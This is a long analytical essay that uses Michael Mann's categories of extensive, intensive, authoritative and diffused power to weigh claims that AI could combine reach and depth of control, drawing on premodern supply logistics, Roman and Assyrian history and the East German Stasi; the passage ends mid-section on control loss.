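# Extensive, intensive, authoritative and diffused power under AI

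## What do extensive, intensive, authoritative and diffused power mean?

In *The Sources of Social Power*, the sociologist Michael Mann classifies power by its reach and depth, and by how it works. Extensive power is the ability to organise many people over a large area for at least minimal, stable cooperation, while intensive power is the ability to organise people tightly and get a high level of mobilisation or commitment from them. Authoritative power consists of definite commands that people knowingly obey, while diffused power spreads through a population without commands, as market prices and customs do.

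These terms help to state two claims about artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that AI ends the trade-off rulers and employers have usually faced between governing many people loosely and governing a few closely. The second is that AI lets someone command what used to spread by itself, such as prices, tastes and opinions. Both claims are hard to judge until the terms are clear, and the idea of commanding diffused power seems contradictory at first.

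Mann defines power as the ability to make people do what they would not have done otherwise, and he traces it to four sources. Ideological power comes from the need for meaning, shared norms and ritual, and religions, nationalism and socialism all draw on it. Economic power comes from the need to extract, transform, distribute and consume what nature yields. Military power is organised physical force, and political power is the central regulation of a territory, in practice by the state. The four overlap, and each has its own organisations. Command is strongest in armies and states, while ideologies and markets typically work without it.

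### Two distinctions, four combinations

The two distinctions go back to the first volume, published in 1986. The sociology dictionary entry *organizational reach*, named after Mann's term for the whole scheme, quotes his definitions. Extensive power organises large numbers of people over "far-flung territories" for "minimally stable cooperation". Intensive power is the ability "to organise tightly and command a high level of mobilization or commitment". Extensive power requires only a little cooperation, as long as it continues, while intensive power requires much more. The sociologist Risto Heiskala explains in *Sota, politiikka, talous, ideologia* that the definition of intensive power holds for any number of participants and any size of area. A sect of forty people and an army of a million could both have it.

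In Heiskala's rendering of the fuller 1986 definitions, authoritative power is willed by a group or institution and involves unambiguous orders and conscious obedience. Diffused power spreads in a more spontaneous, unconscious and decentred way. It leaves people with similar practices that express relations of power, although nobody expressly ordered them. Mann adds in his third volume that people usually experience the constraints of a market as impersonal or even natural, and may hardly notice that power is at work.

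Crossing the two distinctions gives four combinations, and Mann supplied an example for each.

| | Authoritative | Diffused |
|---|---|---|
| **Intensive** | Army command structure | General strike |
| **Extensive** | Militaristic empire | Market exchange |

An army's command structure is the clearest example of power that is both intensive and authoritative. Officers give explicit orders, and soldiers knowingly obey them, sometimes even when it means giving up their lives. This control extends only to members of the army.

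A militaristic empire also works by giving orders, but it asks much less of many more people. *The autonomous power of the state* (Mann, 1984) explains this with two radii of military force. Close to the troops and their supply lines, force can control everyday behaviour, but much further out it can only set broad limits. Distant peoples hand over tribute, perform rituals of submission, perhaps send some soldiers, and refrain from rebellion, because refusal could bring a punitive expedition. These demands are definite and people knowingly meet them, but the emperor otherwise has little say in how they live. The next section explains why marching and supply made this hard to change.

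In a general strike, workers across many trades stop work together, lose their wages and risk dismissal. This takes a high level of commitment, and no superior can order it as an officer orders a private. Unions may call the strike, but it grows as people in one workplace see that others have come out. The example fits its cell less neatly than the others because strike committees do give instructions. But Mann describes diffused power as *more* spontaneous, so it is a matter of degree.

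Market exchange has the widest reach and requires the least commitment from the people involved. The farmer who grows the wheat and the family that eats the bread never meet, and they owe each other nothing beyond the terms of a sale. Still, when the price changes, farmers plant differently and families buy differently without anyone telling them to.

The strike and the empire show that the two distinctions are independent, because intensive power can be diffused and extensive power can be authoritative. Still, intensive power tends to be authoritative and extensive power tends to be diffused. In *Sotsiaalse võimu allikad Michael Manni ajaloolises poliitilises sotsioloogias*, an essay on all four of Mann's volumes, Heiskala (2015) presents the army and the market as the two clear cases and the empire and the strike as in between.

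Most real organisations mix the types. In Mann's account, an economy mobilises labour intensively and by command at the point of production, while markets link the producers extensively and without command. He holds that the greatest power comes from joining reach to depth, by "persuading or coercing more people to do more things collectively". Capitalism evidently joined them long ago, but it did so by dividing the work. A factory has depth over its own workforce, a market has reach over everyone else, and nobody holds both over the same people. Mann's own example is General Motors, which rules the assembly of cars and some of the life chances of its employees, stockholders and customers, but does not rule the territory around Detroit. The link between factory and market can also be loose. *Interrogations Week 8*, a set of seminar notes on Mann by Slez, Chakraborty and colleagues, quotes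 his view that class organisation depends on how tightly local production and wide circuits of exchange fit together. The claim about AI is that a single holder can have reach and depth over the same people at the same time, which is stronger than the claim that an economy contains both kinds of power.

### Close watching and commitment

Under Mann's definition, power is intensive when participants commit a great deal of effort and time or accept serious risks. Surveillance alone doesn't meet this definition. A manager who records every keystroke of a clerk knows a great deal about the clerk but may still get only the minimum, done grudgingly. Participants need not be enthusiastic, since Mann includes coercion as well as persuasion, and a conscript army can be an example of intensive power. But their conduct has to change, and a full record of it doesn't show that it has.

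There is a general reason to expect a gap here. Slez and colleagues quote the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, who argued that workers "always retain some control over the expenditure of effort and diligence", so employers can never quite do without their cooperation. One of the seminar's members objected that this capacity to resist should not be taken for granted, because a workplace's culture can make hard treatment seem normal. The objection is fair, but it concerns whether workers use that control, and employers still have to obtain their effort somehow.

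Mann's comparison of whole states also suggests that more command does not guarantee more commitment. In Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, nearly all significant power passed through the state's chain of command. Yet neither, he writes, mobilised its society in the Second World War as fully as Great Britain, whose government had far less freedom to act without consent. He makes the comparison in a parenthesis, gives no figures and qualifies his explanation with "probably", so it is a useful warning but more a suggestion than a finding.

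Monitoring still matters, because a record of who did what lets a superior reward and punish, which can change behaviour a lot. But the evidence for depth is the change in behaviour, which has to be shown separately from the monitoring.

### Despotic and infrastructural power

Mann drew a further distinction that applies only to states, and writers on state power often use it in place of the other two distinctions. Despotic power is the range of actions that rulers can take without routine negotiation with groups in society. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to penetrate society and carry out its decisions throughout its territory. Mann's example is Lewis Carroll's Queen of Hearts, whom he calls the Red Queen. She can shout "off with his head" and be obeyed if the victim is at hand, but subjects out of her sight are fairly safe. Modern governments have less despotic power than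 she does and far more infrastructural power. As early as 1984, Mann wrote that the state taxed income at source, held a mass of information about everyone, and could enforce its will within the day almost anywhere in its domains.

Despotic and infrastructural power vary separately, which gives four types of state. Medieval European kingdoms had little of either, because kings governed through magnates, clerics and towns that they did not control. Rulers of imperial states such as Rome had almost unlimited rights but few means of reaching into daily life without help from other powerful groups. Mann calls capitalist democracies "despotically weak" and "infrastructurally strong". States that he calls authoritarian, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, come near to having both kinds of power. Ralph Schroeder's *Introduction* to a book of essays on Mann sums up the contrast as power "over"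 society against power "through" it.

Despotic power concerns who gets a say before a decision, so it is independent of reach, depth and command. A despot may rule a valley or a continent. Infrastructural power is closer to these terms, because it combines reach across the whole territory with some depth in everyday life. That depth is limited, though. When an employer deducts income tax and passes it to the treasury, the state gets its money without the taxpayer doing anything. A state could penetrate people's lives a long way like this without mobilising them, and so without gaining intensive power in Mann's sense.

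Infrastructural power also need not belong to the ruler. Voters, parties or wealthy interests that gain control of a decision can use the same means to carry it out in the provinces, which is why Mann can describe a strong state as possibly a mere instrument of groups outside it. But he adds that the more binding rules a state makes, the more likely its officials are to hold despotic power over individuals and marginal minorities, even where dominant groups remain safe from it. Extending a state's reach can therefore leave a business lobby as free as before and a benefit claimant much less free.

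### Can anyone command diffused power?

Authoritative power works by command, and diffused power works without it. A diffused process that someone commands has therefore become authoritative, so the claim that AI "makes diffused power commandable" seems to mean only that AI replaces one kind of power with the other. That may be true and important, but it would hardly be new, since firms already replace prices with orders when they buy a supplier.

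One reply is to separate two relations that the definitions run together. The first is between the person who decides and the means by which something spreads, and the second is between those means and the population. Someone can give orders about the means without anyone in the population receiving an order. Coinage is an old example. Mann lists coins, and weights and measures, among the techniques by which states extended their infrastructural power, because they let people exchange goods under a state guarantee of value. A ruler commands the mint, but the merchant who takes the coin is not told what to buy, from whom or for how much, and would be right to call the trade voluntary.

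The anthropologist Eric Wolf (1990) called this kind of power tactical or organisational power. He defined it as control over the settings in which people act and deal with one another, so a person can have it over someone they never address. He took the idea from Richard Adams, who had defined power as one party's control over flows of energy that make up part of another party's environment. Wolf was dissatisfied with accounts that looked only at transactions between people and left out the arena in which they take place.

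Schroeder reads Mann as holding that all power, even that of an ideology, has to travel through some network or organisation. If so, diffused power always has a carrier, such as a trade route, a currency, a printing trade or a preaching order, and carriers can have owners. Mann himself allowed for such owners when he wrote that ideologies spread diffusely "unless state-led".

When an owner sets the conditions, the result has two of the three features in Mann's definition of diffused power. The people affected receive no command, and they may well not notice that anyone has exercised power. The third feature is missing, because the process has a centre. It still seems better to say that the owner commands the conditions and that the effects reach people in diffused form. Calling the mixture authoritative would hide a practical difference. A person who receives an order knows about it and can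 protest or refuse, whereas someone who sees a price or a fashion as a fact of life has no order to refuse.

The reply can apply too broadly. Governments have always set some conditions of exchange, including tariffs, currencies and market days, but few people would say that this gave them command of the market. Minting coins, for example, makes trade easier without determining what anyone trades. The claim about AI is interesting only if whoever sets the conditions can steer the outcome, and whether anyone can is an empirical question.

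### What would count as evidence

For reach and depth, four questions matter:

1. How many people does the power reach?
2. How much of their conduct or commitment does the holder obtain?
3. How many subordinates does the holder need?
4. How much is lost between order and execution?

The first two are Mann's definitions turned into quantities. The others are included because a ruler with enough officials could always have had more of both. One person can direct only so many subordinates, a limit called the span of control, so reaching more people closely has meant adding officials, usually in layers. Orders get distorted as they pass down through those layers, which students of organisations call control loss. This can happen without disobedience. Heiskala retells an example from Mann's second volume. In 1914 Germany's political leaders counted on Britain staying out of the war if the attack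 on France did not pass through Belgium. They discovered only after ordering the attack that the army had never had a mobilisation plan for any other route, and Britain entered the war.

AI would end the trade-off if the number of people and the depth of their involvement both rose while the staff and the losses did not. If a gain in one of these four came with a worse result in another, that would be the same kind of trade-off rulers have always made. Software makes the staff harder to count. A program that does a clerk's work reduces the number of subordinates, but the engineers, contractors and inspectors who keep it running add to it, so a fair comparison has to include them.

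Whether anyone commands diffused power comes down to three other questions:

1. Does an identifiable person or body decide?
2. Does the decision predictably change what spreads or what people trade?
3. Do people adjust without being told to?

A financial panic fails the first question, because it changes what everyone does but nobody decided on it. The question about prediction separates steering people from merely affecting them. Mann observed that the Cold War superpowers could install friendly governments abroad but could not get them to follow their political wishes closely. A company that alters a service used by millions may likewise have a large effect without getting what it wanted. The last question excludes ordinary orders. If a marketplace tells its sellers to cut their prices or leave, that is authoritative power, however many sellers there are. If it changes the order in which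 buyers see the goods, and sellers then cut their prices of their own accord, that is the other kind of power.

The state that fixes weights and measures easily passes the first of these tests. Its result on the second is mixed, because the ruler can predict which pound weight people will use but almost nothing about what they will weigh with it. It does less well than the mint on the third, because a trader who switches to the official pound knows that the law requires it.

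## Why could rulers before industry not have both reach and depth?

To control people closely, a ruler had to keep soldiers or officials near them, and somebody had to feed those soldiers and officials. Before railways, it was hard to supply them from far away, because food moved overland almost entirely by people and animals, who ate some of it on the way. The historian Bret Devereaux calls this problem the "tyranny of the wagon equation" in *Collections*, a series of essays on how armies supplied themselves. Mann's explanation of why early empires controlled their subjects so loosely rests largely on this problem.

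### How far can food travel?

Suppose a porter carries 60 lb of grain, eats 3 lb a day and walks 12 miles a day. The porter takes the grain from a storehouse to a garrison and walks back, eating from the load in both directions. If the garrison is 60 miles away, the porter walks five days and eats 15 lb each way, so the garrison receives 30 lb, half the load. At 120 miles the round trip takes twenty days and the porter eats all 60 lb. More porters don't help at that distance, since each of them eats everything they bring.

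The number of porters each soldier needs rises steeply well before that point. When a soldier is 60 miles away, a porter's round trip takes ten days and delivers 30 lb. The soldier eats 30 lb in that time, so each soldier needs one porter constantly on the road. At 90 miles, the trip takes fifteen days and delivers 15 lb, while the soldier eats 45 lb, so each soldier needs three porters.

| Distance | Eaten on the round trip | Delivered | Porters per soldier |
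|---|---|---|---|
| 30 miles | 15 lb | 45 lb | one for every three soldiers |
| 60 miles | 30 lb | 30 lb | 1 |
| 90 miles | 45 lb | 15 lb | 3 |
| 120 miles | 60 lb | none | no number is enough |

In general, a garrison *d* miles away needs *d* / (120 − *d*) porters for each soldier.

These assumptions are realistic, but small changes in them change the limit considerably. Three pounds a day matches Devereaux's rule of thumb, but the rations he compares, from Sparta to the Spanish Army of Flanders, are mostly closer to 1 kg (2.2 lb), which would extend the porter's limit to a little over 160 miles. In a later instalment, he calls 12 miles a day fairly brisk for an army, and a slower pace would shorten the limit. The load is the least certain figure. Roman soldiers may have marched with about 120 lb, but most of it was arms and kit, with room for about ten days' food. If a porter could carry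 100 lb of grain, the limit would be 200 miles. The calculation also assumes drinking water along the road. If the porter had to carry three litres a day as well, the limit would fall to about 37 miles, and in practice armies did not go where there was no water.

Animals carry more than people, but they also eat more. A mule carries about 130 kg and needs 2.25 kg of barley a day on top of grass. It would eat its whole load in 57 days with good grazing and in about 20 days without. Without grazing, it therefore has the same limit as the porter in the example, 120 miles there and back. A large wagon with two horses could travel for about 100 days on its own load, but it also has to feed an army. Devereaux cites calculations by the historian Kenneth Chase for thirty infantrymen who find grass for their horses but no other food. With only what they carry themselves, they can go 120 miles. One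 wagon doubles this range, and six wagons extend it to about 400 miles. Doubling it again would take more wagons than men.

Traders also struggled to move food long distances overland. Mann (1977), in *States, Ancient and Modern*, reports an estimate by Owen Lattimore, a scholar of China and its Mongol neighbours, that animals carrying fodder overland would eat all of it within 100 miles. Wheat could be carried farther, but the maximum prices set by the Roman emperor Diocletian imply that a wagonload doubled in price over 300 miles. During a famine in Antioch in 362–363, the emperor Julian and his army had to intervene by force to get grain from two districts only 50 and 100 miles away. It is hard to know how much of the shortage was due to transport and how much to hoarding, but ordinary trade had failed to feed the second city of the Roman East.

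### Ships and foraging

Water transport avoids this problem, because a boat can carry far more food than its crew eats. Egypt could supply Rome with grain across the Mediterranean, while Mann thinks that largely landlocked China was more strictly divided into small local economies. But rulers could not always reach the places they needed to by river or sea.

Foraging changes the result much more. Devereaux considers a Roman army of 19,200 fighting men, with 4,000 other people and 9,800 animals, which needs almost 62 tonnes of food and fodder a day. If the army marches 12 miles a day and sends foragers ten miles out on either side, it covers about 240 square miles daily. If it can take a tenth of the food it finds there, it can feed itself just after the harvest in areas with only about ten inhabitants per square mile, and most of rural Europe had 25 to 50. By winter it needs areas with 20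 to 25 inhabitants per square mile, and an army twice the size needs twice as many.

A foraging army therefore has no fixed range, as long as it keeps moving through farmland at the right time of year. An army that stays in one place has to take food from the same fields every day. It can remain only if the land is rich, if boats can reach it, or if someone nearby collects food for it year-round. Armies could march through many more places than they could occupy, and this mattered more for the shape of empires than exactly how far a porter could walk.

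### The two radii of force

Mann estimates that an army in the Near Eastern empires before Alexander the Great could march about 60 to 75 miles without support. Alexander and the Romans may have extended this to nearly 100 miles, where he thinks it stayed until European farming became much more productive in the eighteenth century. Chase's 120 miles is about 60 miles out and 60 back, so the figures agree if Mann's army kept half its food for the way home. But Mann doesn't show his working, and one of his main sources is Donald Engels's study of Alexander's supplies, which Devereaux describes as the standard reference but dated and somewhat flawed. The estimates are therefore best treated as rough. Armies could go farther than 75 miles, but a general then had to campaign in more than one phase or, more often, negotiate with local allies for supplies.

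Mann describes two radii of military force, a small one of everyday control and a much larger one of punishment at a distance. Everyday control needed good communications and a local surplus to feed the army. In the larger radius, the army only had to come often enough for people to remember it. "Radius" is a little misleading, because Mann describes the area under everyday control as pockets and strips along the main routes. Most peasant farming lay outside that area, and in both Rome and China around nine people in ten worked the land.

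Lattimore placed two more circles inside the military one. The ruler's officials governed a smaller area than his armies could raid, and the area that trade tied together was smaller still. A peasant usually sold goods within four or five miles of home. This is the reverse of a modern economy, in which trade reaches far beyond any one state.

### Why emperors needed local notables

An emperor who wanted taxes, recruits and order 500 miles away could send an army now and then, but he could not feed a large permanent staff there from the capital. Local notables, by contrast, lived off their own land. In Rome and China, landlords rather than the state generally controlled the ploughing animals, mills and local irrigation that peasants needed, so landlords could obtain part of the peasants' surplus in return for the use of these things. A tax collector from outside had to rely more on force.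 Even the most despotic rulers therefore governed through local notables, which is why Mann calls all large agrarian societies "territorially federal".

The arrangement let the emperor govern with fewer staff, but he lost a great deal of control. He could start a policy on his own but needed the landlords to carry it out, and each of them decided how much to pass on. Sending officials instead only postponed the problem, because an official began to turn into a local notable himself once he held land or an office that his family could keep.

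Rulers could also try to do the work with their own soldiers, but the same men could not collect taxes in the provinces and guard the border at the same time. The later Roman Empire used its regional reserves of legionaries to collect taxes, and Mann, following the historian A. H. M. Jones, says this severely weakened its frontier defences.

### Compulsory cooperation

In some places, premodern states did gain deep control over large numbers of people. Mann calls their method compulsory cooperation, a term he takes from the Victorian sociologist Herbert Spencer. Spencer used it for whole societies run on military lines, and Mann extends it to production. He argues that without machines, the usual way to raise output was to make people work harder, and coercion was the easiest way to do that. Soldiers could supervise workers gathered in one place, as in irrigated agriculture, plantations,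 mines and construction, but not a million scattered farms. A small force could therefore control many workers, especially under a central command that could send it where the state needed it.

In Mann's account, this was more than robbery. Conquest kept the peace, and the roads, mostly built by soldiers and forced labourers, helped trade. Coerced labour on large estates also seems to have been more productive than free peasant farming. He concludes that Roman peasants were better off inside the empire than outside it, though he admits there are grounds to doubt the yield figures. Peasants would in any case have found it hard to see that they gained, because the taxes were immediate and the benefits came only if peasants everywhere paid.

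Irrigation is the least certain of the examples. The historian Karl Wittfogel argued in 1957 that large waterworks made a despotic central state necessary in China. Wolfram Eberhard replied that the Chinese empire took shape before it expanded into the regions with extensive irrigation, and that local authorities were as likely as the central government to develop the works. If he is right, concentrated labour in China often gave deep control to local authorities rather than to the emperor. Mines and building sites fit Mann's argument better, since a state could own them outright.

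Compulsory cooperation was intensive in the sense that it made people work much harder than they would have chosen to. There is little sign that they were committed in any other way. Roman writers on farming concentrated on how to direct and control labour, which Moses Finley, a historian of the ancient world, called a policeman's view of the farm.

### Rome, Assyria and the steppe

Rome is the obvious challenge to the trade-off, because its legions had both discipline and reach. Soldiers on distant frontiers obeyed orders that could get them killed. Rome could afford this partly because the state avoided transporting food. Mann adopts the historian Keith Hopkins's argument that rich provinces such as Spain, Egypt and southern Gaul paid their taxes in money, which the state spent in Italy and on the frontiers. The taxpayers then had to earn the money back by selling goods to the regions that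 received it. The state moved only coins, which are light for what they buy, and left traders to move the goods. It commanded the soldiers while a market helped supply them, much as capitalism combines command inside the factory with a market outside it.

Roads sped up orders and troops, but they helped less than their reputation suggests because the animals using them still needed feed. If Mann's estimates are right, Rome's armies could march at most a third to two thirds further without support than earlier armies. The state transport service along the roads, the *cursus publicus*, was so expensive that several emperors tried to cut it back.

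For a few occupations, though, Rome combined distance with close control. By the fourth century, merchant shippers belonged to a compulsory hereditary guild. The duty to ship state cargoes came with certain land, so whoever inherited the land became a shipper. Officials set the fees below cost and compensated shippers by exempting them from the burdens of local government. Some shippers bribed their way out, but the state could enforce the duty because the land was easy to find and there were few shippers.

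It was much harder to do the same to everyone. Mann writes that Diocletian, who reigned from 284 to 305, doubled the army and the bureaucracy to save the empire. Landowners passed the extra taxes down, farmland went out of use, and free peasants put themselves under local landlords for protection from the tax collector. Mann thinks that many peasants died, while Aurelio Bernardi argues that they and their lords evaded the taxes together. On either account, the state ended up with less control over the people it was trying to tax more heavily.

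The Assyrian army is one example of how the large radius worked. Marriott and Radner's *Sustaining the Assyrian Army among Friends and Enemies in 714 BCE* reconstructs a campaign by King Sargon II in the Zagros mountains, between modern Iraq and Iran. The main source is a literary letter to the god Aššur that was probably meant to impress an audience at home, so Marriott and Radner check it against administrative letters where they can. One of these, about a muster in another province, gives a figure of 70,500 litres of grain a day, enough for perhaps 30,000 men. Sargon gathered his army on a fertile plain and crossed the mountains in summer, because snow could block the passes from November and some were not clear until July. On the far side, vassal kings who remembered his bloody campaign of the year before brought him horses, cattle, sheep and camels without a fight. Further on, the king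 of Mannea had flour and wine ready for the troops, and a border fortress held barley and oil. After that the army lived on the granaries of enemy towns, which the harvest had just filled.

The campaign fits Mann's model well, perhaps better than Mann's own examples. The king's reach depended at each stage on food that others had grown and stored, and vassals obeyed because he had recently come in person. The Assyrians had governors beyond the mountains, so their rule there went deeper than collecting tribute. But even in a province, a large army could not stay long without exhausting the supplies.

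Mounted nomads show that a shortage of trained staff, as well as the difficulty of supply, kept rulers from having both reach and depth. Devereaux notes that steppe ponies can live on grass alone, whereas the larger horses of farming countries need grain. Nomad armies could therefore travel far without carrying fodder, and they repeatedly conquered China. The smallest group known to have done so, the Sha-To, had only 10,000 soldiers and ruled in the tenth century. Yet Mann observes that such conquerors usually needed the existing officials and gentry. They had too few literate people of their own who knew how to tax and administer farmers.

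### Religion

Belief was the clearest exception to the trade-off between reach and depth before industry, because people who lived far apart could share a strong commitment to it. Mann describes ideologies as spreading even more diffusely than trade, through networks of people within states and often across their borders. Travellers could carry a belief without adding to their load, and converts could feed visiting preachers. Christianity spread through the Roman Empire for almost three centuries before an emperor backed it, and some of its followers accepted death rather than give it up.

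Religion did not give anyone command over all of this. A church could set up a central authority, but believers could leave it and keep the same commitment. In Numidia, in Roman North Africa, the Donatists broke with the rest of the church in the early fourth century. Their movement seems to have mixed religious and regional separatism with demands for redistribution, though scholars dispute the last of these. The emperors shared a religion with the Donatists but could not get them to agree.

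Chinese rebels had the opposite difficulty. They had devoted local followers but struggled to extend their rule over a large area. Secret societies organised peasant movements with radically egalitarian aims, and most never spread beyond their own district, though four founded dynasties. To get that far, a leader needed the support of the gentry, who had private armies and wider connections. The founder of the Ming dynasty, which came to power in 1368, won them over by playing down his messianic message at the right moment. This helped him gain an empire, but it meant giving up some of what had made his followers so committed.

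### A law or a tendency?

Mann's argument covers several thousand years and rests on other people's research. In 1977 he wrote that he had done no primary research and depended completely on the conventional wisdom of classicists and sinologists. He offered his account of how empires began as a plausible argument and said the sources were too thin for proof. *The Old Question*, a review of his 1986 volume in the London Review of Books, predicts that some readers will accuse him of "potted history at a safe distance from the sources" and others will find him not abstract enough, but treats this as the nature of historical sociology.

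The medieval historian Chris Wickham praised how Mann's book worked theory into history, and wrote in *Historical Materialism, Historical Sociology* (1988) that few historians or sociologists could safely ignore it. But he left open whether Mann had refuted Marx, as Mann had originally hoped to. According to the sociologist Gregor McLennan, Wickham went on to value Mann chiefly for a method very close to historical materialism, the Marxist approach that explains politics by who controls production. McLennan, in *Fin de Sociologie*, thinks this gave Mann too little credit.

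Historical materialism also suggests a rival explanation for the weakness of emperors. If landlords controlled the mills, the ploughing animals and the water, peasants would have depended on them even near the palace, and distance would matter less than Mann supposes. Mann partly answers this in his earlier essay. Some Marxists held that landlords exploited peasants in essentially the same way in Asia and in feudal western Europe, yet Asian states were powerful and European ones were not, so landlords can't be the whole explanation. But distance doesn't explain this difference either, because China was far larger than any feudal kingdom and had the stronger state.

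Better evidence for the trade-off comes from a case that Mann mentions only in a footnote. The early states of Sumer, in southern Mesopotamia, intervened heavily in production while they were confined to irrigated river valleys. When they expanded into the upland pastures, they seem to have intervened less, losing depth as they gained reach. But distance may not be the only cause, since herders on open pasture are harder to supervise than farmers on a canal.

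The limit on how far food could be carried overland is close to a law, although the distance depends on loads, rations and grazing, and the limit does not apply to boats. The trade-off between reach and depth is only a strong tendency. A ruler could bind a few people tightly at a great distance, as Rome did with its shippers, or many people in one place, as in a mine. In religions, wide reach and strong commitment could go together when nobody had to be in charge of both. None of the empires Mann studied closely controlled a scattered peasantry from the centre, though he chose which empires to study. The example of the steppe conquerors suggests that easier transport alone would not have changed this.

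## How far did industrial states and firms escape the limit?

Railways ended the problem of porters eating the food they carried, because locomotives burn coal. A government could therefore keep a garrison in a poor province all year and feed it from a rich one. Before the telegraph, a capital waited at least two weeks to learn what a governor a week's ride away had done with an order, but by telegraph it could question and correct him the same day.

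Files, censuses and taxation at source reduced the ruler's dependence on local notables. Landlords had been useful partly because they knew who lived in a district and what each family owned. A census gives that knowledge to officials who have never been there. With taxation at source, the employer's payroll already lists who earned what, and the treasury deals only with employers, who are far fewer than taxpayers. Mann writes that no state before about 1850 could assess and tax income and wealth at source without the consent of taxpayers or of their neighbours and kin.

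Governments also gained more control over their own officials. An official who lives on a salary and whose file is kept in the capital is much less likely to become a local notable than one who holds land. Mann thought the Soviet Union could control its provincial agents in a way that was "flatly impossible for any previous state". He estimated that even the strongest European states of the twelfth century absorbed less than 2 per cent of national product and raised armies of at most 10,000 to 20,000 men, sometimes for only thirty days.

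In *The Nation-State and Violence* (1985), the sociologist Anthony Giddens describes the same change by distinguishing the scope of rule, meaning how much of people's activity a ruler controls, from its intensity, meaning the severity of the punishments available. (This differs from Mann's intensive power, which concerns what people contribute.) A traditional ruler could have a subject killed but had no regular influence on how that subject spent the day. Modern administrators can influence even intimate details of daily life, and they seldom need to threaten violence to do it.

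Firms used many of the same methods, and Mann argues that almost none of them is inherently tied to the state. Statistics began as a state activity, and large corporations later adopted them. The Soviet state's systems of accounting, communication and surveillance resembled those that capitalist enterprises had pioneered in the West. Mann leaves open whether a state could now keep such techniques to itself.

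According to Schroeder's summary of Mann's second volume, the state shrank relative to the rest of society during the nineteenth century even as it took on more functions. So industrial techniques loosened the limit, at least for tasks that could be done through paperwork. A payroll shows what a clerk earns, but not what she says to her friends or how hard she works. To learn that, a ruler still needed someone close to her to report honestly and someone else to read the reports.

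### The Stasi

East Germany had railways, telephones, registers and files, but its leaders still used an enormous number of people to watch the others. At the end, the Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, which worked for the ruling Socialist Unity Party, had 91,015 full-time employees and 173,000 informants, or about one in fifty East Germans aged 18 to 80, according to the historian Gary Bruce in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad* (ed. Spiekermann, 2014). The Gestapo, the secret police of Nazi Germany, had about 7,000 employees before the war for a population more than three times as large. Estimates of the number of Stasi informants vary. A study by the historian Helmut Müller-Enbergs put it at 189,000 in a country of 16 million, according to DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008).

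These totals overstate how many people carried out surveillance. In Perleberg, a rural district of some 90,000 people that Bruce studied, the Stasi office had 53 employees in 1989, but more than half were typists, guards and other support staff. Bruce puts the number of officers who ran surveillance at 24 in one passage and 18 in another.

| | Number | Residents for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Full-time staff, whole country | 91,015 | 176 |
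| Informants, whole country | 173,000 | 92 |
| Informants, Perleberg | about 624 | 144 |
| Surveillance officers, Perleberg | 18 or 24 | 5,000 or 3,750 |

Over a third of Stasi informants nationally either lent a room for secret meetings or reported only in general terms on the public mood. Each Perleberg officer handled between 26 and 35 informants. In 1988 the office held 2,168 meetings with informants, or three or four per informant. In several other years of the 1980s, informants there wrote more than 5,000 reports a year, and the same few officers had to make sense of them.

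The Stasi struggled to find people it could trust. It demanded exceptional political loyalty from all its employees, from the minister down to the kitchen help. In *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's official handbook on the ministry, the historian Jens Gieseke attributes these demands to fear of infiltration by enemy agents. One future head of a district office improved his chances of being hired only when his fiancée agreed to stop writing to her grandparents in West Germany. The safest recruits were relatives of people who already worked there. Bruce notes that 47 per cent of the staff between 1968 and 1982 had a relative in the secret police.

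Informants were a larger and less reliable group. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* puts their turnover at roughly 10 per cent a year, so the ministry had to recruit some 17,000 new ones annually to keep its numbers steady. Erich Mielke, the minister, warned his officers in 1958 that informants recruited by coercion had damaged the organisation, and he repeated the warning in 1979. Officers still collected compromising material about candidates, because their bonuses and promotions depended largely on how many informants they recruited and met. The leadership also wanted them to avoid recruiting party members, since neighbours knew who was in the party and would be careful around them, but about half of all informants were party members, compared with one in five adults.

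As another short cut, officers waited for tips from headteachers, landlords or factory managers instead of spending months cultivating an informant. Mielke complained about this habit too. In the last years of the regime, at least 40 per cent of monitoring operations in Perleberg began with such contacts or with the opening of mail.

In the same collection, Gieseke reports that strikes and collective petitions by workers fell almost to nothing under constant prosecution. Organised opposition was small and asked only for reforms. From 1961, 70 to 80 per cent of arrests were of people who had tried to leave the country. The Stasi, the Berlin Wall and the regime's social policy all helped keep the regime stable from the 1960s to the 1980s.

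Below that level, the Stasi's control was weak. Workers could complain about wages and shortages, and even tell political jokes, without being punished. In the village of Dabel, where a historian later identified 46 informants, the Stasi tried for years to find out who had painted hostile slogans, including one on the local policeman's house, and failed. Its officers were convinced that the villagers knew. It did even worse in the economy, where it weakened innovation by acting against engineers and managers who had private contacts in the West. When the previously quiet majority protested in 1989, one of their main demands was an end to Stasi surveillance, and the system of rule collapsed quickly.

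The Stasi was much better at stopping people from doing things than at getting them to do things. Most East Germans knew roughly where the limits were and kept within them, and Gieseke takes their efforts to lead inconspicuous lives as evidence of the pressure on them. Few earlier rulers could have affected conduct across a whole country in this way, but it gave the party very little of the commitment that intensive power requires.

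### Did despotism cost mobilisation?

Mann remarked that Britain mobilised more fully in the Second World War than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union, which suggests that dictatorships in general faced this kind of trade-off. He thought the two dictatorships had probably given up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, but he doesn't explain how, beyond calling Britain "participatory". One plausible reading is that a government that has to bargain with unions, employers and parliament also gets their help in carrying out what they agree to.

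It is hard to say what counts as mobilisation. A dictatorship might devote a larger share of its output to the army by letting civilians go without, which would not show that people worked harder or more willingly. A fair test would need figures for output, labour and effort in all three countries.

Historians of Nazi Germany offer some reason to doubt the general rule. Bruce summarises recent work that finds broad enthusiasm for the regime, including large donations to its winter charity and eager participation in its leisure programmes. Ian Kershaw has suggested that a sense of belonging helps to explain why Germans supported the regime to the end. Many also denounced others to the Gestapo unprompted, which is one reason it could manage with so few staff. However, most Germans never denounced anyone, and many who did were pursuing private quarrels. The Stasi also received unsolicited tips,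 and anonymous ones prompted 30 to 50 per cent of its major operations in 1955.

Even so, Bruce sees willing involvement in Nazi Germany but mostly outward accommodation in East Germany. If he is right, two states with great despotic power obtained very different levels of commitment, so despotism alone can't explain a lack of commitment. But this evidence includes no comparison of Germany with Britain and doesn't cover the wartime Soviet Union, so Mann's ranking of the three remains a conjecture.

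### The arithmetic of control loss

Mielke's trouble with his officers is an example of control loss. The standard reference in economics, Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), treats this loss as a limit on how large a firm can usefully become. In a simplified version, *N* is the number of people at the bottom, *s* is the span of control, and *a* is the share of an instruction that survives each step down.

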